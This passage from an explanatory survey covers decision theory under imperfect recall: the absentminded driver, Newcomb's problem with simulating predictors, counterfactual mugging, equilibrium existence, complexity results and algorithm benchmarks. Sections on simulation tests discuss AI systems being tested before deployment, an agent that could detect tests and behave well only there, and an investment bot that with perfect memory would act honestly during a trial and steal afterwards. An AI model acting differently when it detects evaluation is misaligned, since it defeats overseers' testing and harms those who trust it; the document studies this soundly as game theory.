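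Forgetting can even help, because the evidential test changes the choice at all points in an information set together. If the driver with payoffs 0.1, 0 and 1 has a perfect memory, each junction is its own information set, and "Exit at the first, and exit at the second if I get there" is an EDT equilibrium worth 0.1. Driving on at the first junction would lead him to exit at the second and get 0, and the test doesn't apply at the second junction because the policy never reaches it. When he was forgetful, his only EDT equilibrium was worth 1. Berker and colleagues note that better recall can lower a single player's payoff under some equilibrium concepts. They call this a pathology, since the player could always ignore the extra information, and they avoid it by refining the concepts. For the driver, it is enough to also require a sensible choice at the second junction. He would then drive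 on there, and so also at the first.

Not everyone accepts the pairing of theories and belief rules that the chain depends on. The forum post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends combining EDT with other rules, including one that gives the thirder's answer for Sleeping Beauty, against critics who regard Dutch books and double counting as decisive. Someone who combines EDT with the thirder's rule has to accept that the ex ante optimal policy can fail her own test, as it does for the driver who chooses 0.53. She can reply that beliefs should follow the evidence, and that an agent who knows that play has begun has no special reason to follow the plan that was best beforehand.

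The chain also doesn't cover the usual version of Newcomb's problem, because chance events in these decision trees have fixed probabilities, while the predictor's forecast varies with the agent's policy. That changes if the predictor simulates the agent, as in Neal's account of near-perfect predictors. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies generalisations of this idea, on which an agent following CDT might take one box to cause the predictor to fill it.

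## Predictors that run a copy of the agent

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes its forecast by running an exact copy of the agent in an identical room, with what look like the same two boxes. If the copy takes one box, the predictor puts the million in the real second box. If the copy takes both, the predictor leaves that box empty. Neither the agent nor the copy can tell which of them she is. The forecast is then one of the agent's own choices, and the whole problem fits in a decision tree:

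```
copy --- one box --- agent --- one box : 1,000,000
  |                    |
  |                    +------ both    : 1,001,000
  |
  +----- both ------ agent --- one box : 0
                       |
                       +------ both    : 1,000
```

All three decision points belong to one information set, and every course of play passes through it twice. This is absentmindedness, even though nobody has forgotten anything. The copy and the agent count as one player who acts twice and never knows whether it is acting for the first or second time.

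### Why both theories take one box

Let p be the probability of taking one box, with a separate draw for the copy and the agent. The million depends only on the copy's draw and the $1,000 only on the agent's, so

U = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p).

This rises with p, and the best policy is always to take one box.

Each course of play contains one visit as the copy and one as the agent, so a causal thirder has a credence of 1/2 in being the copy. (Halvers agree here.) If she is the copy, taking one box adds $1,000,000 to the real payout. If she is the agent, it loses $1,000. The expected gain is

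1/2 × 1,000,000 − 1/2 × 1,000 = 499,500,

so CDT takes one box, whatever she expects the other to do. Under EDT, she supposes that the copy and the agent both choose as she does, and compares $1,000,000 with $1,000. The evidential gain of 999,000 is exactly twice the causal one. As Neal explains, there are two of her, and each contributes 499,500 by taking one box.

Neal had suggested this in 2006, in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), calls it the only justification for taking one box that makes sense to him.

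The argument also works for less accurate predictors. Cooper and colleagues describe one that tosses a coin to decide whether to run a copy or to fill the box at random, which makes it right 75% of the time. More generally, suppose it runs a copy with probability s and otherwise fills the box with probability 1/2. A thirder's credence that she is the copy is s/(1 + s), and the causal gain from taking one box is

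(1,000,000s − 1,000)/(1 + s).

This is positive when s is above 0.001, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.5005. EDT has the same threshold in the ordinary problem. A causal halver's credence that she is the copy is only s/2, so she needs an accuracy of about 0.501 to take one box. If the accuracy is between 0.5005 and about 0.501, she takes both boxes, even though a policy of taking one would earn more.

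### What the argument assumes

The argument works only if the copy cares about the real agent's payout, since the copy gets no money itself and will probably cease to exist soon after it chooses. If the copy didn't care, an agent who doesn't know which she is should choose as if she were the real one, because nothing she values would be at stake if she were the copy. EDT and CDT would then disagree as before. Neal doubts that such indifference is coherent. He argues that someone who cares nothing for a near-duplicate would seem to have no reason to care about her own future self, who also differs from her a little. One can resist the comparison, because people expect to live through their own futures and the copy has no such prospect. But even slight concern is enough for the argument. If the copy valued the agent's money at a cent on the dollar, taking one box would still have an expected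 gain of 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $4,500.

The copy must also have the same information as the agent. If the real room had a window and the simulated one didn't, there would be two information sets, and the best policy would be to take one box in the room without a window and both boxes in the room with a window. The agent would then leave with $1,001,000, and the prediction would be wrong.

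Finally, the predictor must run a copy of the agent. Aaronson argues that any reliable predictor has to, because a person could base her choice on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name has an even number of letters, and predicting that choice requires a simulation detailed enough to be another copy of her. Neal agrees about near-perfect predictors, but he relies on a functionalist view of consciousness, on which a sufficiently detailed simulation has experiences. If the simulation had no experiences, the agent would know from her own that she was real, and under CDT she should take both boxes.

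Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a person. Neal thinks a close copy may be possible in principle, though it would sometimes choose differently from the original. Copying a program on an ordinary computer is easy, but he treats that as a different problem. An agent who knows that someone can simulate her might also wonder whether there is a real agent, or any money, at all. Neal admits that this worry would be serious in practice, but he sets it aside.

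### A majority of three copies

A predictor with imperfect simulations might run several and follow the majority. In Neal's example there are three copies, and each of them and the agent takes one box with probability p. At least two copies take one box with probability 3p² − 2p³, so

U = 1,000,000(3p² − 2p³) + 1,000(1 − p).

The best policy is now p ≈ 0.99983, which earns eight cents more than always taking one box. If the other copies are certain to take one box, no single copy can change the majority, and the agent might as well take the $1,000. The gain is trivial, but Neal uses it to reject the idea that the agent and her copies must all make the same choice.

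The majority rule also creates a bad CDT equilibrium. The person choosing has a credence of 3/4 in being a copy, but if she expects the others to take both boxes, her choice as a copy wouldn't change the majority. So she would gain nothing by taking one box if she is a copy, and would lose $1,000 if she is the agent. "Always take both", worth $1,000, passes the causal test but fails the evidential test, in which all four choices change together.

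### When the agent can see the money

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees what is in both boxes before she chooses. Under EDT, as under CDT, she should then take both, since her choice is no longer evidence about the contents. Neal reports that defenders of both theories widely accept this.

Her choice can now depend on what she sees, so the rule for filling the second box must be stated carefully. As Neal notes, someone who would take only the second box if it were empty and both boxes if it were full would make any forecast wrong, while someone who would do the reverse would make any forecast right. Suppose, then, that the predictor fills the second box exactly when it forecasts that she would take only that box *on seeing it full*. With a reliable predictor, a policy of taking only the second box earns $1,000,000, and a policy of taking both earns $1,000. Before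 the forecast she would want the policy of taking one box, but under both theories she should take both boxes once she sees the money.

Now suppose that the predictor makes this forecast by showing a copy a full box. Let q be the probability of taking one box on seeing it full, and suppose that she takes both if she sees it empty. The copy always sees a full box. With probability q it takes one, and the agent then sees a full box too. With probability 1 − q the agent finds an empty box and leaves with $1,000. So

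U = q[1,000,000q + 1,001,000(1 − q)] + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − q²).

The slope is 1,000,000 − 2,000q, which is positive for every q, so the best policy is to take one box.

She sees a full box 1 + q times in expectation. A thirder who sees a full box therefore has credence 1/(1 + q) that she is the copy. The causal gain from taking one box is the slope divided by 1 + q.

| q | Credence that she is the copy | Causal gain from taking one box |
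| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 2/3 | 666,000 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 499,000 |

CDT now takes one box in every row. In the top row, someone who would always take both boxes can infer from seeing the million that she is the copy, since the real agent would have found the box empty. She is certain to see a full box at least once, so EDT with double halving ranks policies by U and also takes one box.

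Seeing the million no longer shows that the real agent will get it. If she were certain that she was the real agent, taking both boxes would still be the better choice under both theories. But a credence of slightly more than 0.1% in being the copy is enough to make taking only one box the better choice under CDT.

The best policy depends on what the predictor shows the copy. Suppose it shows the copy an empty box, and puts $1,000,000 in the agent's box if the copy takes only the empty one. The best policy is then to take only that box when it is empty and both boxes when it is full. The copy takes only the empty box, so the agent finds the million, takes both boxes, and leaves with $1,001,000.

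### Paying after the coin has landed

In counterfactual mugging, a similar problem, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000 only if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. She knows these rules. The coin has landed tails, and he asks her for the $100.

Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950. Once the coin has landed tails, paying costs the agent $100 and cannot benefit her. A CDT agent refuses because paying has no good effects, and an EDT agent refuses because paying is not evidence of any benefit she could still receive. EDT recommends following the best policy in the ordinary Newcomb problem but not here, because the agent has already learned how the coin landed.

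*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* argues that a causal agent may pay if she might be the predictor's simulation. Suppose that after heads the predictor runs a copy of her, tells it that the coin landed tails and asks it for $100. After tails, the predictor asks the agent herself. When asked, she has a credence of 1/2 that she is the copy, and paying has a causal value of $4,950. Thirders and halvers agree in this case, as do CDT and EDT, because only one request is made whichever way the coin lands.

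This requires her to distrust strong evidence. She may have watched the coin land tails, but the copy must have the same experience even though the real coin landed heads. If she can rule out being the copy, she has reason to pay only under a theory that evaluates policies from before the toss.

### Choosing acts and choosing policies

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows why evaluating whole policies instead of single acts isn't enough to make EDT pay. It considers an agent that acts and observes in turn, and it calculates the value of a plan step by step from the probabilities of the next observation. A causal agent intervenes on its next act. An *action-evidential* agent conditions on its next act, and a *policy-evidential* agent conditions on everything it plans to do from then on. There is no separate policy version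 of CDT, because intervening on later acts gives the agent no evidence about the next observation.

They compare the three on several problems. In one, before the forecast, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that will cost it another $2,000 if it takes both boxes. In another, the agent can look into the second box before choosing.

The last problem resembles the smoking lesion. Petting a kitten is pleasant and harmless, but it is a sign of an unpleasant parasite. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten.

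| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb's problem | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| With the contract | Doesn't sign, one box | Doesn't sign, one box | Signs, one box |
| With the chance to look | Doesn't look, one box | Doesn't look, one box | Indifferent to looking, both boxes |
| Parasite and doctor | Sees the doctor, wouldn't pet | Skips the doctor, wouldn't pet | Sees the doctor, would pet |

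The causal agent signs because it expects about $700,000 if it signs and $1,000 if it doesn't. The policy-evidential agent skips the doctor because it plans not to pet any kitten it meets and treats this plan as evidence that it is healthy. It has this evidence even if no kitten appears. The action-evidential agent gets such evidence only if it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor first.

Both evidential agents avoid looking into the box, like the follower of EDT in Wells's variant. The policy-evidential agent plans its whole future, but it still conditions on everything it has already seen. So it would take both boxes in the ordinary transparent version and refuse to pay after tails. To take only one box and to pay, an agent must rank policies by their expected utility *before* the observation and then follow the best one whatever it observes, as in "updateless" decision theory.

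Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither EDT nor CDT is the final answer, because the goal is to get the most utility and each theory does badly in some of their problems. But "the most utility" is ambiguous in counterfactual mugging. A policy of paying gains $4,950 on average when evaluated before the toss, while the act of paying loses $100 after tails. Whether paying performs well therefore depends on the measure, and Sjölander complains that authors often claim that one decision theory outperforms another without defining good performance.

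Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, gives a different reason to take one box. The agent treats her decision as the output of a calculation and asks what would follow if that calculation had a different result. If the predictor has worked through the same calculation, the forecast changes along with her act. Cooper and colleagues contrast this with the argument about copies, in which an agent who may be a copy influences the forecast if she is the copy and what she takes from the boxes if she is not. In functional decision theory she influences both at once, so taking one box gains 999,000 rather than 499,500.

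By this reasoning, she should leave the $1,000 in the transparent version even if she is certain that she is the real agent, because the predictor calculated what she would do on seeing a full box. She can still smoke in the lesion case, because the lesion doesn't involve any calculation of her decision and so stays fixed when she imagines deciding differently.

It is hard to say what would be true if a fixed calculation had a different result, much as it is hard to say what would follow if 7 × 8 were 55. Everitt and colleagues noted in 2015 that no one had yet explicitly formalised updateless theory or the related "timeless" theory. A causal theorist can also reject the starting point, because the predictor has already finished its calculation and nothing the agent does now will alter the result, even though her own calculation may match it.

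### Testing someone before trusting them

The predictor could also be another player with a reason to run the copy. Suppose that a lender simulates a borrower and makes the loan only if the simulated borrower repays it. The borrower gets 0 without a loan, 1 if he repays a real loan and 4 if he keeps the money. He can't tell the test from the real thing. If he repays with probability c, then

U = c[c + 4(1 − c)] = 4c − 3c².

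This is the absentminded driver's problem. Failing the test corresponds to leaving at the first exit, keeping a real loan corresponds to getting home, and repaying it corresponds to ending up at the motel. The best policy is again c = 2/3, so one test doesn't make him fully reliable.

If he has to pass n tests before he gets the loan, U = 4cⁿ − 3cⁿ⁺¹. The best c rises from 2/3 with one test to 8/9 with two and 1 with three. But with two or more tests, "never repay" becomes a CDT equilibrium worth 0, because if he repaid just once, he would still fail another test.

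One reason Tewolde and colleagues give for studying imperfect recall in AI is a case like this, in which one agent may simulate another to check that it will be trustworthy later. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* credits Kovařík and colleagues with introducing the framework of "simulation games" in 2023, and applies it to institutions that test AI systems in simulated environments before deployment. Such tests are informative only if the system can't distinguish them from real use and doesn't remember whether it has been tested before.

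The paper's example of a failed test is the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests. In the lending game, a borrower who could recognise the test would repay there, keep the real loan and get 4. Kovarik (2024) acknowledges that some may consider studying such scenarios a waste of time, but thinks they provide important insights into the foundations of decision theory and game theory.

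### Predictors that use statistics

This argument depends on the predictor running a copy of the agent. If the predictor relies only on her age, education or answers to a questionnaire, she can be sure that she is not a copy, and under CDT she takes both boxes.

Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which a predictor called Cassandra is right 99% of the time. A philosophy student takes both boxes and finds the second one empty. Viger, Hefer and Viger favour taking one box, but they mention that Cassandra asked the student only whether she studied philosophy. The student knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, so she can infer before choosing that the second box is empty, and EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes. If she doesn't know what other students do and considers herself typical, the theories conflict again, because there is no copy of her to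 consider under CDT.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with the forecast even if the predictor doesn't literally simulate her. Their reasoning is that if something will act exactly as she does, she might treat it as a copy. They ask how far this can go, using a prisoner's dilemma between twins. Theodora makes her choice twice, with amnesia in between, and her sister Dorothea benefits only if Theodora cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she thinks Theodora will cooperate each time with probability

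1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora would behave in this way if, each time, she ran three copies of Dorothea, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and otherwise did the opposite. Dorothea can therefore reason as if there were six copies of her and one original, which gives her a credence of 6/7 in being a copy. CDT then accepts always defecting, cooperating with probability about 0.36, or cooperating with probability about 0.88. The last is the best policy when judged before play, and the second is the worst.

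The researchers prove that this method always admits the best policy when a finite number of copies can model the dependence. For smoother dependence that doesn't fit such a model, they adjust the agent's self-locating beliefs directly.

It's hard to regard these credences as beliefs about where Dorothea is. Adding copies that Theodora runs and then ignores would raise Dorothea's credence in being a copy without changing which policies CDT accepts. A causal theorist can also object that the twins' choices may be correlated only because of their upbringing, in which case Theodora contains no copies of anyone. If agents identified with everything that correlates with their acts, CDT would lose the distinction between causation and correlation that lets Susan smoke.

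The method fails completely for some predictors. *How to formalize predictors* mentions one that reads the agent's exact probabilities and fills the box unless she is certain to take both. She does better the closer her probability of taking one box is to zero, but at zero she loses the million and her expected payoff drops abruptly, so there is no best policy. Cooper and colleagues show that in some problems with jumps of this kind, no reasonable rule for self-locating belief always lets CDT accept the best policy, even when there is one.

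## Several forgetful players, and the work of finding equilibria

In games with several players, each player applies the same tests for EDT and CDT equilibria while holding the other players' strategies fixed. Tewolde and colleagues note that every Nash equilibrium is still an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is still a CDT equilibrium. A single agent always has a best policy, so all three kinds of equilibrium exist for it. A game with several forgetful players may have no Nash equilibrium, and then the existence of EDT and CDT equilibria needs a separate argument.

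### The forgetful penalty shoot-out

Philipp Wichardt published a simple example in 2008, which Tewolde and colleagues retell as a penalty shoot-out. The shooter chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before she kicks, when she has forgotten her first choice. She scores only if her two choices match and the goalkeeper jumps to the other side. The shooter has imperfect recall but isn't absentminded, because she can tell the two moments apart.

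Suppose she picks left with probability m the first time and n the second, and the keeper jumps left with probability g. Her chance of scoring is

mn(1 − g) + (1 − m)(1 − n)g.

She wants this to be high and he wants it to be low. If g is below 1/2, her best strategy is to choose left both times, but then he should always jump left. If g is above 1/2, her best strategy is to choose right both times, but then he should always jump right. If g is exactly 1/2, her best strategies are "always left" and "always right", and he should jump to whichever side she picks. So there is no Nash equilibrium in behaviour strategies.

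If all three probabilities are 1/2, the shooter scores a quarter of the time. The keeper can't lower that chance, since it is 1/4 whichever way he jumps. The shooter could double it by always choosing left, but she would have to change both choices. Changing only one gains her nothing, because the other will still differ from it half the time. So 50/50 play is both an EDT and a CDT equilibrium.

In another equilibrium, she always chooses left and he always jumps left. She never scores, but changing one of her choices would only make her miss.

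If the shooter could toss a coin beforehand to decide between choosing left twice and right twice, the game would have a Nash equilibrium in which she scores half the time against a keeper who jumps at random. Tewolde and colleagues exclude this because she would have to remember the toss. Without the toss, she can guarantee herself at most a 1/4 chance of scoring, while the keeper cannot hold her chance below 1/2. They prove that a two-player zero-sum game has a Nash equilibrium exactly when these two bounds are equal.

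### Why a causal equilibrium always exists

Lambert and colleagues proved that every finite game has a CDT equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues give a more direct proof, based on a rule for revising strategies:

1. For each act at each information set, calculate how much the player would gain, in expected utility judged before play, by switching to it at a single decision point. Call this the act's advantage.
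2. Add the advantage to the act's probability if it is positive.
3. Rescale the probabilities at each information set so that they add up to 1.

This rule continuously maps each combination of strategies to another, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some combination unchanged. No act has a positive advantage in that combination. The causal value of a lottery is the average of the values of its acts, so the advantages of the acts in use average to zero, and at least one of them is zero or less. If some act had a positive advantage, step 3 would lower the probability of an act in use whose advantage is zero or less, and the combination would change.

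The evidential value of a lottery isn't an average of this kind if the player is absentminded, because one course of play can use the same probability several times. A game by Lambert and colleagues shows what goes wrong. A driver flees from a policeman on a motorway with two exits that she can't tell apart. She is always caught at the second exit, where there is a camera. The policeman waits either at the first exit or further along the motorway. If she drives on with probability p at each exit and he waits at the first with probability q, she escapes with probability

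p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

For any q above zero, this curve bends upwards, so its highest point is always at one end. Her best policy is to always exit if q is below 1/2 and to always drive on if q is above 1/2, and no mixture of the two is ever best. Against either policy, the policeman knows where to wait, and she then wants to switch. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium. Each player has only one information set, so the EDT equilibria are the same as the Nash equilibria, and the game has no EDT equilibrium either.

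It does have a CDT equilibrium, with p ≈ 0.62 and q ≈ 0.45. At an exit, she thinks there is a 62% chance that it is the first. Exiting and driving on then have the same causal value, about 0.34. Before play, her chance of escaping is 38%. But always exiting would give her a 55% chance against the same policeman, and p ≈ 0.62 is the worst policy she could follow against him. So we can't infer much about how well the players do in a CDT equilibrium from the guarantee that one exists.

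EDT equilibria can fail to exist only if there are several players and at least one of them is absentminded. Without absentmindedness, as in the shoot-out, EDT and CDT equilibria coincide, so the proof that CDT equilibria exist also applies to EDT equilibria.

### Controlling one act or choosing a whole strategy

Even when a game has a Nash equilibrium, it may depend on an empty threat. Suppose the driver can surrender before she reaches the motorway, for a payoff of 0 to each player. If she flees, the policeman can ram her car, which gives each of them −1, or let her go on to the motorway, where an escape gives her 1 and him −1. In one Nash equilibrium, she surrenders because he would ram her. But if she did flee, he would do better to let her go on, since she might not escape. Game theorists usually rule out such threats by requiring *sequential equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy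 is also optimal at points that play never reaches. This game has no sequential equilibrium, because the chase on the motorway has no Nash equilibrium.

Lambert and colleagues adapt four standard equilibrium concepts by letting a player reconsider only her present act. The weakest of the resulting concepts, the multiselves agent equilibrium, is the CDT equilibrium. The other three, in increasing order of strictness, are the multiselves Nash, sequential and perfect equilibria, and an equilibrium of any kind is also an equilibrium of every weaker kind. Every finite game has at least one equilibrium of each kind, and with perfect recall the four concepts reduce to the standard ones. In the extended chase, the driver can flee, the policeman can let her go, and both can then play the CDT equilibrium on the motorway. Neither would gain by changing their first choice, because fleeing gives the driver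 an expected 0.38 rather than 0, and letting her go gives the policeman an expected −0.38 rather than −1.

The existence proof assumes that beliefs follow visit frequencies, as under generalised thirding. Lambert and colleagues leave open whether the result holds under other belief rules. They also accept that their concepts suit situations in which a player can't control her later acts, as in an organisation whose members can't communicate.

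In *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, Halpern and Pass (2022) start from the other extreme, where players choose whole strategies before the game and commit to them. The strategies must remain optimal even at points that play doesn't reach, but a player isn't allowed to consider a change that would require different acts at two points she can't tell apart. This restriction rules out the tempting change of plan in a game by Piccione and Rubinstein that resembles Battigalli's coin game. A player who will forget the chance move can't switch to a strategy that chooses left after one chance move and right after the other.

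Halpern and Pass let players randomise both before the game, over behaviour strategies, and during it. Both are necessary because a game John Isbell described in 1957 has no Nash equilibrium if players may do only one. Halpern and Pass prove that when players can do both, every finite game has a *perfect equilibrium*, which is roughly one that survives small chances of each player making a mistake.

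The two approaches give different answers in the games above. If the shooter can toss a coin beforehand and remember her strategy, she scores half the time instead of a quarter. The driver can toss a coin to choose between "always exit" and "always drive on" and escape half the time instead of 38% of the time. This advantage depends on memory because, as Halpern and Pass point out, a player who forgets her own plan may not be able to reconstruct it. If "left" and "right" are equally good as long as she is consistent, she can't recover which one she chose by working out the best strategy again.

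### How hard the equilibria are to find

Computer scientists classify problems by how the work grows with the size of the problem, in the worst case. A problem is *hard* for a class if it is at least as difficult as everything in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. These are the classes that matter here:

- **P**: a computer can solve the problem in a number of steps that grows only as a power of its size.
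- **NP**: the question has a yes-or-no answer, and someone who is shown a solution can check a "yes" quickly. Most researchers believe that NP-complete problems have no fast general method.
- **Σ₂ᵖ**: the question has the form "is there a choice that works against every reply?" Even a machine that answered NP questions instantly would probably find some of these slow.
- **∃ℝ**: the question is whether some polynomial equations and inequalities have a solution in real numbers. The class ∃∀ℝ also allows conditions that must hold for all values of some of the variables.
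- **PPAD, PLS and CLS**: a solution certainly exists, and the task is to find one. For PPAD, a fixed-point argument guarantees it. For PLS, the guarantee is that a series of improvements must end somewhere. CLS contains the problems that belong to both. Nobody knows a fast method for the hardest problems in these classes, but researchers believe they are easier than NP-hard ones.

In an approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Fine approximation allows computing time to grow only as a power of the number of correct digits, while coarse approximation allows it to grow as a power of 1/ε, so each extra digit can multiply the time.

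The results combine the 2023 and 2024 papers by Tewolde and colleagues with earlier work.

| Task | Exact | Fine approximation | Coarse approximation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One player: can any policy reach a given utility? | ∃ℝ-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| One player: find an EDT equilibrium | No known result | PLS-complete* | In P* |
| One player: find a CDT equilibrium | No known result | CLS-complete | In P |
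| Several players: is there a Nash equilibrium? | ∃ℝ-hard, in ∃∀ℝ | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Several players: is there an EDT equilibrium? | ∃ℝ-hard, in ∃∀ℝ | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Several players: find a CDT equilibrium | No known result | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |

The asterisks mark results that require a fixed limit on the number of acts per information set. Solving the approximate existence questions only requires distinguishing games with an exact equilibrium from games without even an approximate one.

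A simple method for one player shows why the limit on acts matters. The method picks an information set, finds the best lottery there with everything else fixed, and adopts it if it raises expected utility by more than ε. Expected utility can't exceed 1, so this happens at most 1/ε times, which is manageable for a coarse approximation. But finding the best lottery means maximising a polynomial, which is hard if there are many acts. Tewolde and colleagues showed in 2023 that, without the limit, no polynomial-time method can find even a coarse approximation to an EDT equilibrium unless NP-complete problems have fast randomised solutions. With several players, the method can also cycle, because one player's improvement may hurt another.

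These problems are hard even with very little forgetting. For one player, optimal play is NP-hard in trees with a single information set and only three moves from start to finish, and also in slightly deeper trees without absentmindedness. Deciding whether an EDT equilibrium exists is hard even in two-player zero-sum games where each player has one information set. Tewolde and colleagues also show that these problems stay hard without chance events. Forgetting does not move the problem of finding a CDT equilibrium into a harder complexity class, because finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game is already PPAD-complete.

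Tewolde and colleagues ask whether these results make causal reasoning more suitable for agents with limited computing power. The results do give such agents a practical reason to look for a CDT equilibrium. But CDT equilibria are easier to find partly because the causal test accepts more policies, including bad ones such as always leaving the motorway too early. And for one player with few acts, a coarse EDT equilibrium can also be found in polynomial time.

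### Algorithms on 61 test problems

Worst cases may be rare, so it is also worth testing how algorithms perform on particular problems. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, from February 2026, did this on 61 one-player problems of three kinds. In the first, someone tests an agent in simulation before deploying it. In the second, an agent searches a network for suitable people but must forget whom it has rejected. The third consists of random trees.

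Gurobi, a commercial program that searches for the global optimum, finished on only 28% of the problems. It failed on simulation problems with more than about 100,000 decision and end points, and on other problems with more than about 20,000. The remaining methods use the slopes of expected utility to search for CDT equilibria. Projected gradient descent, which requires the user to choose a step size, shifts the policy a small step in the direction of the slopes, then moves it to the nearest set of valid probabilities.

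Regret matching needs no step size. The variant called RM+ works as follows:

1. Start with any policy, and give every act a score of zero.
2. At each information set, calculate the slope for each act, which is its causal value times the expected number of visits.
3. Subtract the average slope, weighted by the current probabilities, and add the result to the act's score. This is its regret, a measure of how much better it would have been than the current mixture.
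4. Reset any negative score to zero.
5. Choose each act from now on with probability proportional to its score. If all the scores are zero, keep the current policy.
6. Repeat from step 2 until no act is noticeably better than the mixture.

This can be fast, as in the original absentminded driver problem. If the driver drives on with probability p, the slopes are 4 − 2p for driving on and 4p for exiting.

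| Round | p | Slope, drive on | Slope, exit | Score, drive on | Score, exit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.500 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 3.60 | 0.80 | 2.74 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.656 | 2.69 | 2.62 | 2.76 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 0.664 | 2.67 | 2.66 | 2.77 | 1.39 |

After two wild swings, he is close to his best policy of 2/3.

In the study, RM+ converged on 90% of the problems and gradient descent on 72%. On 70% of them, RM+ matched the highest value that any method found, compared with 44% for gradient descent. The table shows some typical problems, with the value reached and the median time over twelve runs.

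| Problem and size of tree | Gurobi | Gradient descent | AMSGrad | RM+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search, 1,000 | 13.00, 84 s | 13.00, 0.13 s | 13.00, 0.13 s | 13.00, 0.36 s |
| Search, 2.2 million | None | 16.20, unfinished | 15.87, 23 min | 16.36, 193 min |
| Random, 42,000 | 0.69, unfinished | 0.55, unfinished | 0.65, 39 s | 0.65, 6 min |
| Random, 23 million | None | 0.94, 217 min | 0.97, 13 min | 0.96, 23 min |
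| Simulation, 540,000 | 6.41, unfinished | 8.54, 48 s | 8.54, 159 s | 8.54, 19 s |
| Simulation, 4 million | None | 14.01, 45 min | 14.01, 21 min | 14.01, 7 min |

The paper claims that regret matching is often faster than gradient descent by orders of magnitude, but on the 21 problems timed in the main text, RM+ is less than ten times as fast wherever both finish, and it is slower on a few small problems. The gap may be larger where gradient descent ran out of time. AMSGrad, a more elaborate gradient method, converged most often, on 98% of the problems. But the researchers tried 27 settings of it on each problem and reported the best, while RM+ has no settings to tune.

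None of the fast methods is guaranteed to find a good policy. They found the optimum on every listed problem that Gurobi solved, but on the random tree of size 42,000, Gurobi's unfinished search found a better policy than any of them did. The researchers also constructed a problem in which gradient descent and regret matching both settle on an arbitrarily bad policy.

### What remembering is worth

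One could instead give the agent a better memory. Berker and colleagues define the *value of recall* as a player's utility with perfect recall divided by her utility without it. Perfect recall restores only what she once knew. If a single agent plays optimally in both cases, the ratio is at least 1. For the original driver it is 3, since he would get 4 with perfect recall and gets 4/3 without it.

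They prove that a single optimal agent gains nothing from memory if there is no absentmindedness or chance. For example, the patient who knows the time of day but not whether she has taken her pill can decide in advance to take it only in the morning, and she needs no memory to carry out that plan.

Absentmindedness alone can make memory extremely valuable. Suppose an agent must choose left for the first half of n rounds and right for the second half, and gets a payoff of 1 only if it makes no mistakes. It always succeeds if it has a memory, but otherwise it can do no better than toss a fair coin each round, which succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ. The value of recall, which is the ratio of the two expected payoffs, is therefore 2ⁿ, or 1,024 for ten rounds.

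Chance can have a similar but smaller effect. Suppose an agent sees which of n equally likely numbers comes up and must name it twice, but forgets it after the first time. It succeeds with probability 1/n, whereas with perfect recall it would always succeed, so the value of recall is n. Berker and colleagues prove that these two examples are the worst of their kind and that the combined effect is at most the product of the two.

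With several players, a better memory can hurt everyone. In one example, Alice can try out an investment bot called Bobble and then trust it with her money. If Bobble cheats during the trial, the game ends and it gets nothing. If it cheats afterwards, it keeps the money. A Bobble that can't tell whether the trial is over does best by behaving honestly, so Alice trusts it and both gain. With perfect recall, Bobble would behave honestly during the trial and steal later. Alice would foresee this and not trust it with her money.

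Calculating the value of recall is NP-hard even for one player. Choosing which memories to restore when only a few can be restored is also NP-hard, even with an oracle that supplies optimal policies.

### Forgetful games that are easier to solve

Optimal play is easier to compute for some kinds of forgetting than for others. In games with *A-loss recall*, a player forgets only which acts she chose earlier, or things that follow from those choices, and never what she has learned about chance. The patient who forgets whether she took her morning pill has A-loss recall. A computer can find optimal play for a single player of this kind in polynomial time.

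Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) extend this to games that have A-loss recall if one reorders the acts. In their example, Alice and Bob form a team that counts as one player. After a die roll, Alice picks heads or tails, and then Bob does. They win if their picks match after an even roll or differ after an odd one. Alice gets a hint about the roll, but Bob sees neither the roll nor her pick. The team has the hint when Alice moves and has lost it when Bob moves, so it lacks A-loss recall.

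But Bob could just as well move first, because his pick can't depend on anything and the payoff depends only on the roll and the two picks. After the swap, the team has forgotten only Bob's pick by the time Alice moves, so the game has A-loss recall. A computer can check in polynomial time whether such a reordering exists.

Gimbert and colleagues also show how to convert any game without absentmindedness into an equivalent one with A-loss recall. The new game may be exponentially larger, as expected, since otherwise NP-hard problems could be solved quickly. They give an algorithm that finds the smallest such game.

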